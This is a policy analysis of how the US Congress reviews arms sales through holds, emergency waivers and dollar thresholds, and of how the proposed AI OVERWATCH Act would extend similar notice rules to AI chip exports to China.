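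These votes are a poor measure of senators' views on selling bulldozers. Jim Risch, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that the resolutions could embolden Iran, with which the United States was then at war. Chris Coons, a Democrat, voted against them and then said that his votes did not endorse the Israeli government's actions. A senator who objects to one item in a sale can only vote yes or no on the resolution, and others will read that vote as a statement about the ally.

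The votes also came late. The administration had approved the bulldozers in February 2025 and the bombs in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Block Military Equipment Sales to Israel* (2026), and had used the emergency waiver for both. The Senate voted on the bulldozers almost fourteen months after the administration had called the sale too urgent for a 15-day review. If Israel was still waiting for any of the bulldozers by then, waiting 15 days for the review would have done little harm.

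### Informal review and holds

Much of the bargaining takes place before the formal notice, at a stage the AECA does not mention. This stage began with a letter of 18 February 1976 to Senator Hubert Humphrey from Lieutenant General H. M. Fish, who ran the Pentagon's arms sales agency. Fish promised that the department would give Congress classified advance notice of sales. Congress was then working on the bill that Ford vetoed that May, so the promise may have been an attempt to avoid stricter requirements.

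Since 2012 the State Department has called this stage "tiered review". It works roughly like this:

1. The department sends an informal notice to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They get it 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer.
2. Members and their staff ask questions in confidence. They can ask for changes to the sale or for assurances about how the buyer will use the weapons.
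3. The chair and the ranking member of each committee (the ranking member is the senior member of the minority party) either clear the sale or place a hold on it.
4. Once they have cleared it, the department sends the formal notice and the review period begins.

The committees can start reviewing commercial sales even earlier, because the State Department forwards companies' licence applications as soon as it receives them. It does not do the same for government sales.

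Tina Kaidanow, a State Department official, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that confidentiality protects the relationship with the buyer. A public Senate vote against a sale can offend the buyer even if the sale goes through. In private, the department can reduce an order or add a condition without the buyer learning who asked for the change.

Holds also let the minority party delay a sale even when it would lose any floor vote, because its ranking member can refuse to clear the sale. But the department has traditionally respected holds from only four of the 535 members of Congress, and the others may not even know that a sale is under discussion.

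The State Department's inspector general wrote in 2020 that the department "generally will not formally notify" a transfer that is under a hold. Nothing prevents it from doing so, however, and Congress could hardly make holds binding by law, because after *Chadha* even a whole chamber cannot block an executive decision on its own, so a single committee leader cannot either. Holds last only as long as the administration thinks the committees' goodwill is worth the delay.

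### Bypassed holds and emergency waivers

In February 2025 the Trump administration bypassed a hold on an arms package for Israel. Later that year it bypassed a hold by Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, on transfers to the United Arab Emirates, which critics accused of arming one side in Sudan's civil war. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, called holds one of the few practical instruments Congress has in arms sales and described the bypasses as a serious blow to them. It also raised concerns about reforms meant to speed up sales, including an effort led by Representative Mast, who later sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act.

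If the department ignores a hold, it breaks a custom, but Congress still gets a formal notice and 15 or 30 days to review the sale. The emergency waiver, by contrast, is in the statute and removes that review period.

Before 2019, administrations had used the waiver for sales to Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia. When the Biden administration used it for Israel in December 2023, PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) still described such decisions as rare. The table lists the waivers since 2019. The rows up to March 2026 come from a Congressional Research Service guide. The last row comes from a summary of the guide's 13 May 2026 update by Legis1, a political news service.

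| Date | Buyer | What the waivers covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Jordan | 22 transfers, including guided bombs |
| April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 2023 | Israel | Tank cartridges, then artillery shells three weeks later |
| April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Support for Hawk missiles; three rocket launchers |
| February 2025 | Israel | Bulldozers, bombs and guidance kits |
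| March 2026 | Israel | Bombs |
| March 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Radar, an anti-drone system, air-to-air missiles, F-16 munitions |
| March 2026 | Jordan, Kuwait | Aircraft and munitions support; air-defence radars |
| May 2026 | Israel, United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar | Guided rockets, air-defence systems and services |

Rubio, Trump's Secretary of State, used the waiver for five countries between March and May 2026. Legis1 concludes that the administration treats emergency authority as routine and the review period as an optional delay. That seems too harsh for the Gulf states, which were buying radars and air defences during a nearby war with Iran. Their situation was close to what an emergency exception is for. The criticism fits the bulldozers much better.

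Members can still object after a waiver, but objecting no longer delays the sale. A week after the March waivers for the Emirates, Senator Chris Van Hollen and two colleagues introduced a resolution against sales to that country (the U.S. Senate's *Providing for congressional disapproval of the proposed foreign military sales* (2026)), but the government was already free to sign any sale covered by a waiver. In July, supporters of a bill to tighten the AECA's human rights rules complained that the executive had "too often bypassed Congress" (the Office of Senator Murray's *Values in Arms Export Act of 2026* (2026)).

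Members of Congress still place holds. On 16 September 2026, Meeks announced that he would not clear the administration's proposed $2.8 billion weapons sale to Israel, which included 40,000 two-thousand-pound bombs. He said he lacked sufficient assurance that Israel would use the bombs lawfully and protect civilians. AP judged in *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration's plan to sell heavy bombs* (ABC News, 2026) that his objection would probably make no difference, since Rubio could declare an emergency once Congress was formally notified.

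But two days later, Everett and Mueller (2026) revealed in *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel* that Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had been blocking the same sale since July. The administration had ignored holds before and could have used an emergency waiver, yet it had let this one stand for about two months. This is only one case, and of delay rather than refusal, but it would be hard to explain if holds no longer mattered at all.

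### Does the threat of a vote shape what presidents propose?

Defenders of the review usually argue that it affects sales before any vote. The Congressional Research Service writes that strong opposition in Congress has affected the timing and make-up of some sales, and that it "may have dissuaded" presidents from formally proposing others. The Jordanian Hawks, the AWACS commitments and the Stingers are good evidence of changes in timing and make-up. The Service is right to be tentative about dissuasion.

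A record of no blocked sales is consistent with two opposite explanations. Presidents may ignore Congress because they know they can win, or they may judge Congress so well that they never propose a sale it would block.

The informal notices would be the best evidence. With all of them, a researcher could compare each one with the later formal notice, if there was one, and see which sales shrank, gained conditions or were never formally proposed. Internal memos would also help if they showed officials dropping a sale because they expected to lose a vote. But the informal notices are confidential so that failed proposals stay out of public view, and a sale that officials abandon before writing a notice may leave no record.

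Even a complete list of abandoned sales would be hard to interpret. A buyer may run out of money, choose a French aircraft instead or fall out with Washington for unrelated reasons. Officials who never wanted to make a sale can tell the buyer that Congress would not allow it. They can also pad a package with items that they are willing to lose, and then give those up as a concession. If the Stingers were padding, Congress got less in 1986 than it seemed to. (Officials may also keep a sale below the notification threshold, which avoids the formal review altogether.)

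Without the notices, we can compare only the public cases. In 1981 Reagan made written commitments to win votes and got two more than he needed. In 1986 he had exactly the 34 senators he needed, after dropping the Stinger missiles from the sale. In 2019 Trump had the support of between 39 and 41 senators when 29 or 30 would have been enough, and the Congressional Research Service mentions no concession. On arms for Israel, opponents have not yet won a Senate majority, let alone two-thirds.

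This pattern suggests that the threat of a vote works when the President might lose, and does little otherwise. There are only three cases, and they involved different presidents and buyers. But if the pattern is real, it supports the view that Congress lost influence when it switched to joint resolutions.

Sceptics such as the Stimson Center and the critics of the 1986 change expect a president to veto almost any joint resolution and win. On this view, the formal review has not been a real threat for decades, and whatever influence Congress kept came from holds, which the administration has now shown it can ignore. A defender can answer that presidents have reasons to avoid even a fight they would win, because it takes up the Senate's time, embarrasses the buyer and forces members of the president's own party to vote on the record. That may be why earlier administrations generally respected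 holds although no law required them to.

The planned sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia may offer some evidence. In September 2026 it still had to go through congressional review, where it was likely to meet opposition, according to *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* (Morganbesser, 2026). If the formal notice contains limits on the aircraft that the Saudis did not ask for, Congress may well have influenced the terms. The administration could also have wanted those limits itself, for instance to protect the F-35's technology, and only the confidential exchanges with the committees would show where the limits came from.

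## Does a dollar threshold catch the sales that matter?

Congress can bargain over an arms sale only if it knows about the sale in advance, and under the AECA that depends mostly on the price. Congress set the first threshold in 1974 and has revised or added to it in four later statutes, which the Congressional Research Service lists:

| Year | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Set a threshold of $25 million for defence articles and services |
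| 1976 | Added a threshold of $7 million for major defense equipment |
| 1980 | Added a threshold of $200 million for design and construction services |
| 1981 | Doubled $7 million to $14 million, and $25 million to $50 million |
| 2002 | Set higher thresholds for NATO, its members and a few other allies, a group that South Korea and Israel joined later: $25 million for major defense equipment, $100 million for other articles and services, $300 million for design and construction |

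Construction probably has the highest threshold because a runway or a barracks can cost a great deal and add little firepower. Major defense equipment has a much lower threshold. The AECA puts an item in that class if it is among the more sensitive entries on the US Munitions List, the government's list of military goods, and cost more than $50 million to develop or more than $200 million to produce in total. Cost therefore helps determine both which threshold applies to a weapon and whether a particular order reaches it.

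### What inflation has done to the figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index averaged 49.3 in 1974, 90.9 in 1981 and about 322 in 2025. Prices in 2025 were about 6.5 times as high as in 1974 and 3.5 times as high as in 1981. To keep up with inflation, the 1974 threshold of $25 million would have had to rise to about $163 million by 2025, and the 1981 threshold of $14 million to about $50 million.

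In 1981 Congress raised the threshold from $25 million to $50 million, slightly more than the $46 million needed to keep up with the 84 per cent rise in prices since 1974. It has not changed the thresholds for most buyers since then.

As a result, the procedure covers sales that are smaller and smaller in real terms, though Congress never voted to widen its review. An order for $14 million of missiles in 2025 was worth about $4 million in 1981 prices, less than a third of the threshold at the time. The wider review suits anyone who wants more oversight, but committee staff who have to read more small notices may have less time for the large ones.

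Consumer prices probably understate the change, because advanced weapons have risen in price much faster than ordinary goods. Nelson based the original $25 million on the price of a fighter squadron. In 2025, $163 million would not have come close to buying a squadron of any current American fighter, so the threshold would now be far higher if Congress had kept to that standard.

### The push to raise them

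On 6 February 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to adjust the thresholds for inflation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Approves Threshold Increases for Arms Sales Notifications* (2024). In a letter of 7 April 2025, Secretary of State Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Congress to raise the $25 million threshold for NATO allies to $55 million or more, according to Shetty's *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* (2025). Two days later Trump signed an executive order meant to speed up government arms sales, partly by cutting the "rules and regulations" (quoted by the Stimson Center) for developing, carrying out and monitoring them.

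On 23 May Representative Ryan Zinke, a Montana Republican who leads a House task force on arms sales, introduced the Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act, which would raise nine dollar thresholds. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Increase Notification Thresholds for Arms Sales* (2025) attributes the bill to inflation and geopolitical change and lists a Democrat, Jimmy Panetta, as a co-sponsor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still split along party lines when it approved the bill in July, 27 to 23.

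The increases then stalled. The House passed several other arms sales reforms in that December's defence bill, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *HFAC-Led Foreign Military Sales Reforms Pass in the NDAA* (2025), mentions no change to the thresholds. The old thresholds were still law in June 2026, when Zinke proposed higher ones for the next defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table compares his figures with those that would offset consumer price inflation up to 2025.

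| Type of sale | Current threshold | Zinke's amendment | Current threshold adjusted for inflation since Congress set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major defense equipment, most buyers | $14 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Other articles and services, most buyers | $50 million | $105 million | $177 million |
| Design and construction, most buyers | $200 million | $410 million | $780 million |
| Major defense equipment, allies | $25 million | $55 million | $45 million |
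| Other articles and services, allies | $100 million | $205 million | $179 million |
| Design and construction, allies | $300 million | $615 million | $537 million |

For most buyers, the amendment would undo only part of the effect of inflation, and Congress would still see smaller sales than it asked to see in 1981. For allies, it would go somewhat further than inflation since 2002 can justify. (Shetty reports that the 2025 bill would have raised the allies' figure from $25 million to $105 million. In the amendment, $105 million is the figure for ordinary defence articles going to other buyers.)

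The amendment would also raise the cost tests that define major defense equipment, to $105 million for development and $410 million for production. Suppose a missile cost $80 million to develop and $300 million to produce. It now counts as major defense equipment, so the President must notify Congress of any order worth $14 million or more. Under the amendment, the missile would no longer qualify, and the threshold for most buyers would rise to $105 million. The President could then sell one of those buyers $90 million of these missiles without a formal notice.

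Colby Goodman, a researcher at the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., called the 2025 bill "one of the largest rollbacks of congressional oversight" of arms sales in fifty years. The group's statement, *New House Bill Would Increase Risks of U.S. Arms Sales* (2025), warned that the executive could approve far more sales without review. When members of Congress proposed an earlier increase in the threshold, the Stimson Center argued that it would make American weapons more likely to reach violent and repressive forces. By contrast, Congress.wiki's summary of Zinke's bill, *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025*, calls the bill "primarily technical and procedural".

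The inflation figures are evidence against calling the bill a historic rollback, at least for buyers outside the allied group. But they don't reflect how much Congress's position has weakened since it lost the power to block a sale by concurrent resolution. Most of its remaining influence comes from the informal review, which officials conduct only for sales that will later need a formal notice. A higher threshold would therefore exempt more sales from committee holds as well as from formal notice.

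Goodman also doubted that the bill would speed up sales, because most delays arise inside the executive branch. That is plausible for an ordinary sale, which spends at most 70 days in Congress's informal and formal reviews combined. Contested sales can wait much longer. When Secretary Pompeo declared his emergency in May 2019, members of Congress had been holding six of the 22 transfers for over a year. But those 22 averaged almost $370 million, so higher thresholds would probably have exempted few of them from review.

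### Thousands of small transfers

The best evidence of what a dollar threshold misses comes from the inquiry into those same emergency transfers. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) examined how the department handled arms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and found that it "regularly approved" transfers too small to require notice to Congress. Some were components for precision-guided munitions, the same kind of item that members of Congress had put on hold in larger cases because Saudi-led air strikes were killing civilians in Yemen. The department broke no law, because the AECA requires no notice below the thresholds.

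The inspectors counted 4,221 of these transfers since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total, according to CNN (2020). The period ended in late 2019, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy. The 22 emergency transfers were worth about $8.1 billion. So the transfers the department approved below the thresholds for the two Gulf countries, over roughly three years, were worth more than those it pushed through in the emergency.

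An average of about $2.7 million per transfer is what one would expect from a lot of routine business, such as spare parts, repairs and technical data for aircraft the two countries already owned. The total shows that members could hold up a large sale of guided bombs while the department lawfully approved parts for such bombs in smaller lots. It does not show how much of the money was spent on bomb components, or that anyone split a large order to avoid Congress.

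A large programme can easily consist of sales that each fall below the threshold, because the threshold applies to each letter of offer or commercial contract, not to a country's total purchases in a year. Suppose Saudi Arabia wants $60 million of fuzes, sensors and control fins for guided bombs, none of which counts as major defense equipment. A single contract would exceed the $50 million threshold, so Congress would get a notice and 30 days to object. If the Saudis instead sign a $20 million contract for each type of part, perhaps with three different companies, no formal notice is due. Nor is one due if they sign a separate $20 million contract each year for three years.

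There is often an innocent reason for this. Air forces reorder parts as they use them, and different companies make different parts. Still, some members of Congress have worried about deliberate splitting. A House bill whose text appears on Congress.wiki would raise the thresholds and require the State Department's inspector general to report on "structuring payments" to avoid them. In banking, structuring means breaking up a deposit to stay below a reporting limit. Pairing the two provisions makes sense because a higher threshold makes splitting easier.

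Starting with a small sale and enlarging it is a harder way to avoid notifying Congress, because additions to a case count towards its total. In 2026 an extra $150 million took a helicopter sale to Israel over the limit, according to PolicyRisk's *$150M Helicopter Boost Pushes Israel Arms Sale Over Notification Limit*. But nobody has to add separate cases together, so several sales that are each below the threshold can go unnotified even if their total exceeds it.

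A sale below the threshold also stays out of public view. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee receives a formal notice, its chairman has the unclassified part printed in the Congressional Record so that all senators can see it, as Risch (2026) explained to the Senate in July in *Arms Sales Notification*. There is no such notice for a $2.7 million shipment of bomb parts, so senators may not know about the sale and would then be unable to force a vote on it.

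### Tests that do not depend on price alone

Congress has tried to make up for the faults of price by adding other tests. The simplest is a lower threshold for products that are dangerous but cheap. Congress must be notified of commercially licensed firearms sales of $1 million or more, which would be a thousand rifles at $1,000 each. For most buyers, the threshold is $14 million for missiles, $50 million for ordinary military supplies and $200 million for construction work. The ratios between these thresholds are crude, but they show that Congress never regarded a dollar of every kind of sale as equally dangerous.

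The executive can sometimes change which threshold applies without a vote in Congress. In January 2020 it moved the licensing of some firearms from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose regulation requires notice of certain semiautomatic firearms exports at $4 million. For a rifle covered by both rules, the move raised the threshold from $1 million to $4 million.

The AECA requires extra reports on certain missile technology because of what the item is. These goods are listed in the annex to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Section 71(d) of the act, for example, requires a report to Congress on some licences worth less than $50 million if the goods would support another country's space rockets, since a rocket that can launch a satellite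 can be adapted to carry a warhead.

The regime applies its strictest controls to rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Because this test doesn't depend on price, it can cover an inexpensive rocket but not an expensive radar. Applying it requires engineers, though, because a rocket flies further with a lighter payload, and its maker may not advertise the best combination of payload and range. Congress can also loosen the controls on systems that meet the test. Shetty reports that the House committee that approved Zinke's bill also approved one that would let the government exempt some of these systems from licensing under binding agreements with other countries.

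The easier terms for NATO and the five named countries depend on the buyer, and they apply only if the sale does not involve a country outside the group. They save Congress a good deal of work on sales to buyers it trusts, but they fit Israel, one of the five, badly. Sales to Israel have divided the Senate more than any others in recent years, yet they have a higher threshold and half the review period of sales to a country such as Indonesia.

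### When a weapon changes after the notice

Warships take years to build, and their electronics may be out of date before delivery. A President could notify Congress of a modest system and later deliver a much better one at about the same price. The upgrade rule in section 36(b)(5) is meant for this situation.

A recent notice about Australian warships shows what a dollar threshold would miss. In January 2020 the US government notified Congress of about $1.5 billion in combat systems and related support for three destroyers and three frigates, and an addition in 2024 brought the total to $2 billion. On 16 October 2026, according to Political Gadgets' *Arms Sales Notification Summary* (2026), it reported that Australia would also receive a new navigation and timing unit, jam-resistant military GPS equipment, and encryption modules for telling friendly forces from hostile ones.

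These items cost $6 million, half of it for major defense equipment, and the total value of the case did not change. As a separate sale to Australia, they would have fallen far short of the $25 million and $100 million thresholds. Yet the equipment includes secret technology and affects how well the ships can fight when an enemy jams their signals.

Congress's power over an upgrade still depends on the upgrade's price. If it is below $14 million for major defense equipment or $50 million for other articles (the thresholds are higher for allies), the committees receive only a report with a detailed justification, which does not start a new review period. At or above those amounts, the President must submit a new notice, and Congress can use the fast procedure for a resolution of disapproval.

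The executive branch has used upgrade reports for larger quantities as well as better technology. In February 2025 the Trump administration sent one to tell Congress that Israel would receive more items, including another 10,000 artillery shells, under a December 2023 sale. The Biden administration had used an emergency waiver for the original sale, so Congress never had a review period for it.

The upgrade rule has two weaknesses. Executive branch officials decide whether an item has become more sensitive or capable, and a vague original notice leaves them more room to say that it has not. The rule also misses sales that began below the threshold, because they have no original notice to compare the item with. The seller can improve the product in such a sale without a report unless the extra cost takes the whole case over the threshold.

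### Why price has lasted

Price has remained central to the procedure for fifty years because it is easy to use. Buyer and seller have to agree on a price anyway. A licensing officer can tell whether a contract is worth $13 million or $15 million without knowing how the missile works, and a member of Congress can check the answer. In a government sale, the notice contains an estimated price because it comes before the final contract, but a small error matters only if the sale is close to the threshold.

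A seller also has little reason to lie about the price, because a contract that understates it brings in less money, whereas understating a missile's range in a licence application loses the seller no money. The obvious way to cheat is to split an order. Congress could make that harder and still use a dollar threshold by adding together a country's related purchases over a year or two. Officials would have to decide which purchases were related, but they could start from the contracts.

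A dollar threshold also covers weapons that did not exist when Congress wrote the law. If a company invents a new kind of drone, a $60 million order from most buyers will require notice to Congress from the first day. A rule based on a technical list would not apply until someone added the drone to the list.

A dollar threshold mainly needs to be adjusted for inflation, and even that is easy to get wrong. McCormick (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, proposed to raise the firearms threshold to $5 million and link it to consumer prices. But the text adjusts the original $5 million only by the rise in prices over the latest twelve months. Read literally, the threshold would be $5.2 million after a year of 4 per cent inflation and $5.1 million after a following year of 2 per cent, falling while prices were still rising.

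## What has Congress borrowed from arms sales review for AI chips?

The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the notice and waiting period used for arms sales to exports of AI chips, but without a dollar threshold. The Commerce Department would have to tell Congress about a planned export if the chip is fast enough and the buyer is from China or one of a few other countries.

There are three versions: H.R. 6875, which Representative Mast introduced in December 2025; S. 4456, a Senate bill of April 2026; and the provisions in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, whose final text came out on 8 December 2026. They differ most in how Congress could block a licence and how long the fastest chips would stay banned.

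### The decision to sell the H200

President Trump's December 2025 decision covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. David Sacks, the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips. In his view, strict controls had let local chipmakers such as Huawei take the Chinese market and had cost American companies revenue. Under the new policy, the Treasury would collect a 25 per cent tariff on the chips.

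The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule required exporters to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers check who uses the chips, to prevent military use. It also capped shipments of each chip at half its US sales. Khawam points out that this cap would still let China buy nearly 900,000 chips as powerful as the H200, roughly twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026.

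Critics doubted that anyone could enforce the conditions. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that buyers can redirect chips once the chips are inside China, and that the most likely buyers have documented ties to its military. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought no policy could allow these sales and still be enforceable and protect national security. He wanted to ban all AI chip exports to China.

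Congress had already tried to limit these sales in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. It passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

### From committee to the defence bill

On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 6875 by 42 to 2, with one member voting present. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, followed on 30 April. Republican Jim Banks of Indiana sponsored it, with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors.

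The Senate bill went to the Banking Committee. Notices about chips would go to that committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but not to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which has reviewed arms sales for fifty years.

The chip provisions then became part of the annual defence bill. The House had passed an earlier version of that bill in July by 216 votes to 212, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of how much support chip controls have.

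Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills to the final text. Shortly afterwards, at a hearing, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China illegally. Banks used the hearing to press for quick passage. He also cited a new Ronald Reagan Institute survey, saying over 60 per cent of Americans opposed sending the best chips to China. The survey actually found that 57 per cent supported strictly limiting such sales and 36 per cent were against, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

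The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Neither chamber had voted on it by then, so it was not yet law. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week.

Putting the chip provisions in the defence bill makes them hard to veto. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a President who objected only to the chip provisions would have to reject the whole bill. But if Congress later passed a resolution against a particular chip licence, it would probably reach the President on its own, and he could veto it without rejecting anything else.

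### How the bill measures a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of a chip's speed that US export rules use to decide which AI chips are controlled. It equals the trillions of operations the chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H200 does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

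The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a company could sell many small chips that were each below the TPP limit but together matched the performance of a large one.

S. 4456 puts chips made for data centres into two classes. A "covered" chip needs a licence, and Congress must receive notice before the Commerce Department approves it. A chip is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

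- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more (the bill also sets limits for the speed of links to other chips, and for the two speeds combined)

The bill also covers chips that already fall under the Commerce Department's entries for advanced chips, and products that contain a covered chip.

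A "restricted" chip is one the Commerce Department cannot license for these buyers. The main tests are a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a performance density of 21 or more with a TPP of at least 1,600. The table applies these tests to three Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Class under S. 4456 |
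|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Covered, because of its memory |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Covered |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Restricted |

The H20 shows why the bill has a memory test. Nvidia designed the chip for China to stay within the export rules of the time, and its TPP is just over 1 per cent below 2,400. Its performance density is about 2.9, also below the third test's limit of 3.2. But its memory is almost as fast as the H200's. When a finished model answers a user, the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's weights from memory, so fast memory can matter more than calculating speed. The H20 is therefore much better at running models than you would expect from its TPP.

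To discourage companies from designing new chips just below the 21,000 limit, S. 4456 also restricts any chip "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026" that meets one of the first three tests for a covered chip. A chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000 would be banned, while the H200, which is three times as fast, could still be sold after notice to Congress. This is odd if the aim is to keep computing power from China, but Nvidia would gain nothing from designing a new chip with a TPP of 20,900.

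Khawam is mostly right to conclude that companies could not design future chips around the rules, but the rule for new chips leaves out the memory test. If Nvidia launched an exact copy of the H20 in 2027, the copy would be covered but not restricted, and the Commerce Department could license it after notifying Congress.

### Every order counts, but only to some buyers

Congress already receives notices for some weapons under the Commerce Department's control, depending on the value of the order, but S. 4456 sets no minimum value or quantity. A licence to send one H200 to a university in Hong Kong would require the same notice and 30-day wait as a licence to send 100,000 to a Chinese cloud company. This avoids the main weakness of the dollar threshold for arms, because splitting an order into smaller licences would only create more notices. However, the committees might have to pick out the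 important licences from many trivial ones.

The bill applies to buyers in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Secretary of State could add others from a Commerce Department list of countries under a US arms embargo. The bill also applies to companies elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these countries, so a Chinese company could not avoid the review by buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary.

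Under S. 4456, Congress would receive notices only of chip exports to adversaries, whereas arms sales notices mostly concern allies and partners, because the United States does not sell weapons to China or Iran. The bill would not normally require notice of the chip exports to the United Arab Emirates that a senator condemned in February 2026, however large they were.

S. 4456 would loosen the rules for some exports to other countries. American cloud companies that met security and ownership standards could install covered chips abroad without the usual licences, as long as they kept control of the chips. Each company would have to keep at least half of its total processing performance in the United States. Khawam sees this as a way to tie allied countries to American technology before they turn to Chinese suppliers.

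Congress would receive notice only of exports for which someone applies for a licence, so its review would miss smuggled chips. At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). To address smuggling, the Chip Security Act, another bill in the defence package, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for chips abroad. The package would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, which a Chinese company can rent in a foreign data centre without importing anything.

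### What the Commerce Department would have to certify

Under S. 4456, the committees would receive the licence application and the proposed licence, with the number of chips, the final user and any conditions. The department would also have to certify that:

1. enforceable safeguards ensure that the user has not supported, does not support and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly;
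2. the export will not harm the US defence industry or the supply of chips to American customers;
3. the export will not harm the US lead in installed computing power over the buyer's country;
4. the export will not harm national security.

Each certification would have to include the analysis behind it and an assessment of how the export affects American leadership in AI. The Director of National Intelligence could submit a different assessment, which would give Congress a second opinion from inside the executive branch. The AECA has no such provision for an ordinary arms notice.

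Read literally, these certifications would rule out most sales to China. The Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the likely buyers, as a Chinese military company, so it is hard to see how anyone could certify that Tencent gives the military no indirect support. The certification about computing power is even harder to satisfy, because every chip that goes to China narrows the American lead a little.

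An administration that wanted to sell could still certify each licence on the grounds that the order was too small to affect the national balance, even if a year's licences together had a large effect. The bill's notice provisions do not specify who would check a certification or what would happen if it proved false. They may still be useful in practice because officials would have to put their reasons in writing, where Congress could question them.

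### Thirty days, or sixty in summer

The department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence, or 60 days if it sent the notice between 10 July and 7 September. The longer period is a sensible response to the old tactic of sending a notice just before the summer recess.

The fixed dates leave some room for the same trick. If the department sent a notice on 9 July, it could approve the licence on 8 August, when many members would be away. If it sent the notice a day later, the earliest approval date would be 8 September. The bill also makes no allowance for the winter holidays.

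S. 4456 would first cancel every licence already issued for covered chips to these buyers. The department would have to deny new applications until 14 days after it gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", which would set out how the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration eager to resume sales could end the freeze early by writing it quickly.

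The strategy would also have to address whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones, a question central to the dispute over the H200. Sacks's argument depends largely on the answer being yes. So far, the evidence Khawam gathers suggests the answer is no. Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, and it reportedly required companies that bought the H200 to buy Chinese chips as well. The vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association said that imports would not weaken China's determination to develop its own technology. He had reason to say so whatever China planned to do, so the purchasing rules are stronger evidence.

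### Could Congress block a licence?

The versions differ on what would happen after Congress received a notice:

| | H.R. 6875, January 2026 | S. 4456, April 2026 | Defence bill, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a licence | 30 days, 60 in summer | 30 days, 60 in summer | 30 days |
| How Congress could block a licence | Joint resolution of disapproval | No special procedure | Press accounts mention a power to block, but not its form |
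| Fastest chips | Banned, with no end date | Banned, with no end date | Banned for at least 18 months |

Khawam says the House bill's review borrows directly from the Arms Export Control Act, including the joint resolution of disapproval. He does not describe a fast-track procedure like the one that lets a single senator force a vote on an arms sale.

The Senate bill requires notice to Congress and a waiting period but does not provide for a resolution of disapproval. Congress could still pass an ordinary law to block a licence, but the committee responsible could refuse to act on it, and opponents in the Senate could filibuster. Congress was in much the same position on arms sales between *Chadha* and the 1986 law.

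It is not clear which approach the negotiators chose for the defence bill. Faisal writes that the bill would give Congress 30 days to block licences for advanced chips outside the ban, and Shepardson and Freifeld write that it would give Congress power over chip exports. Both descriptions suggest a resolution of disapproval, but they would also fit a waiting period alone, since Congress could pass a law during those 30 days.

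A fast procedure would probably not change which licences Congress could block. Opponents need 67 votes to override a veto in a full Senate, but only 60 to end a filibuster. A group large enough to block a licence could therefore also force a vote, provided the Senate's leaders made time for one.

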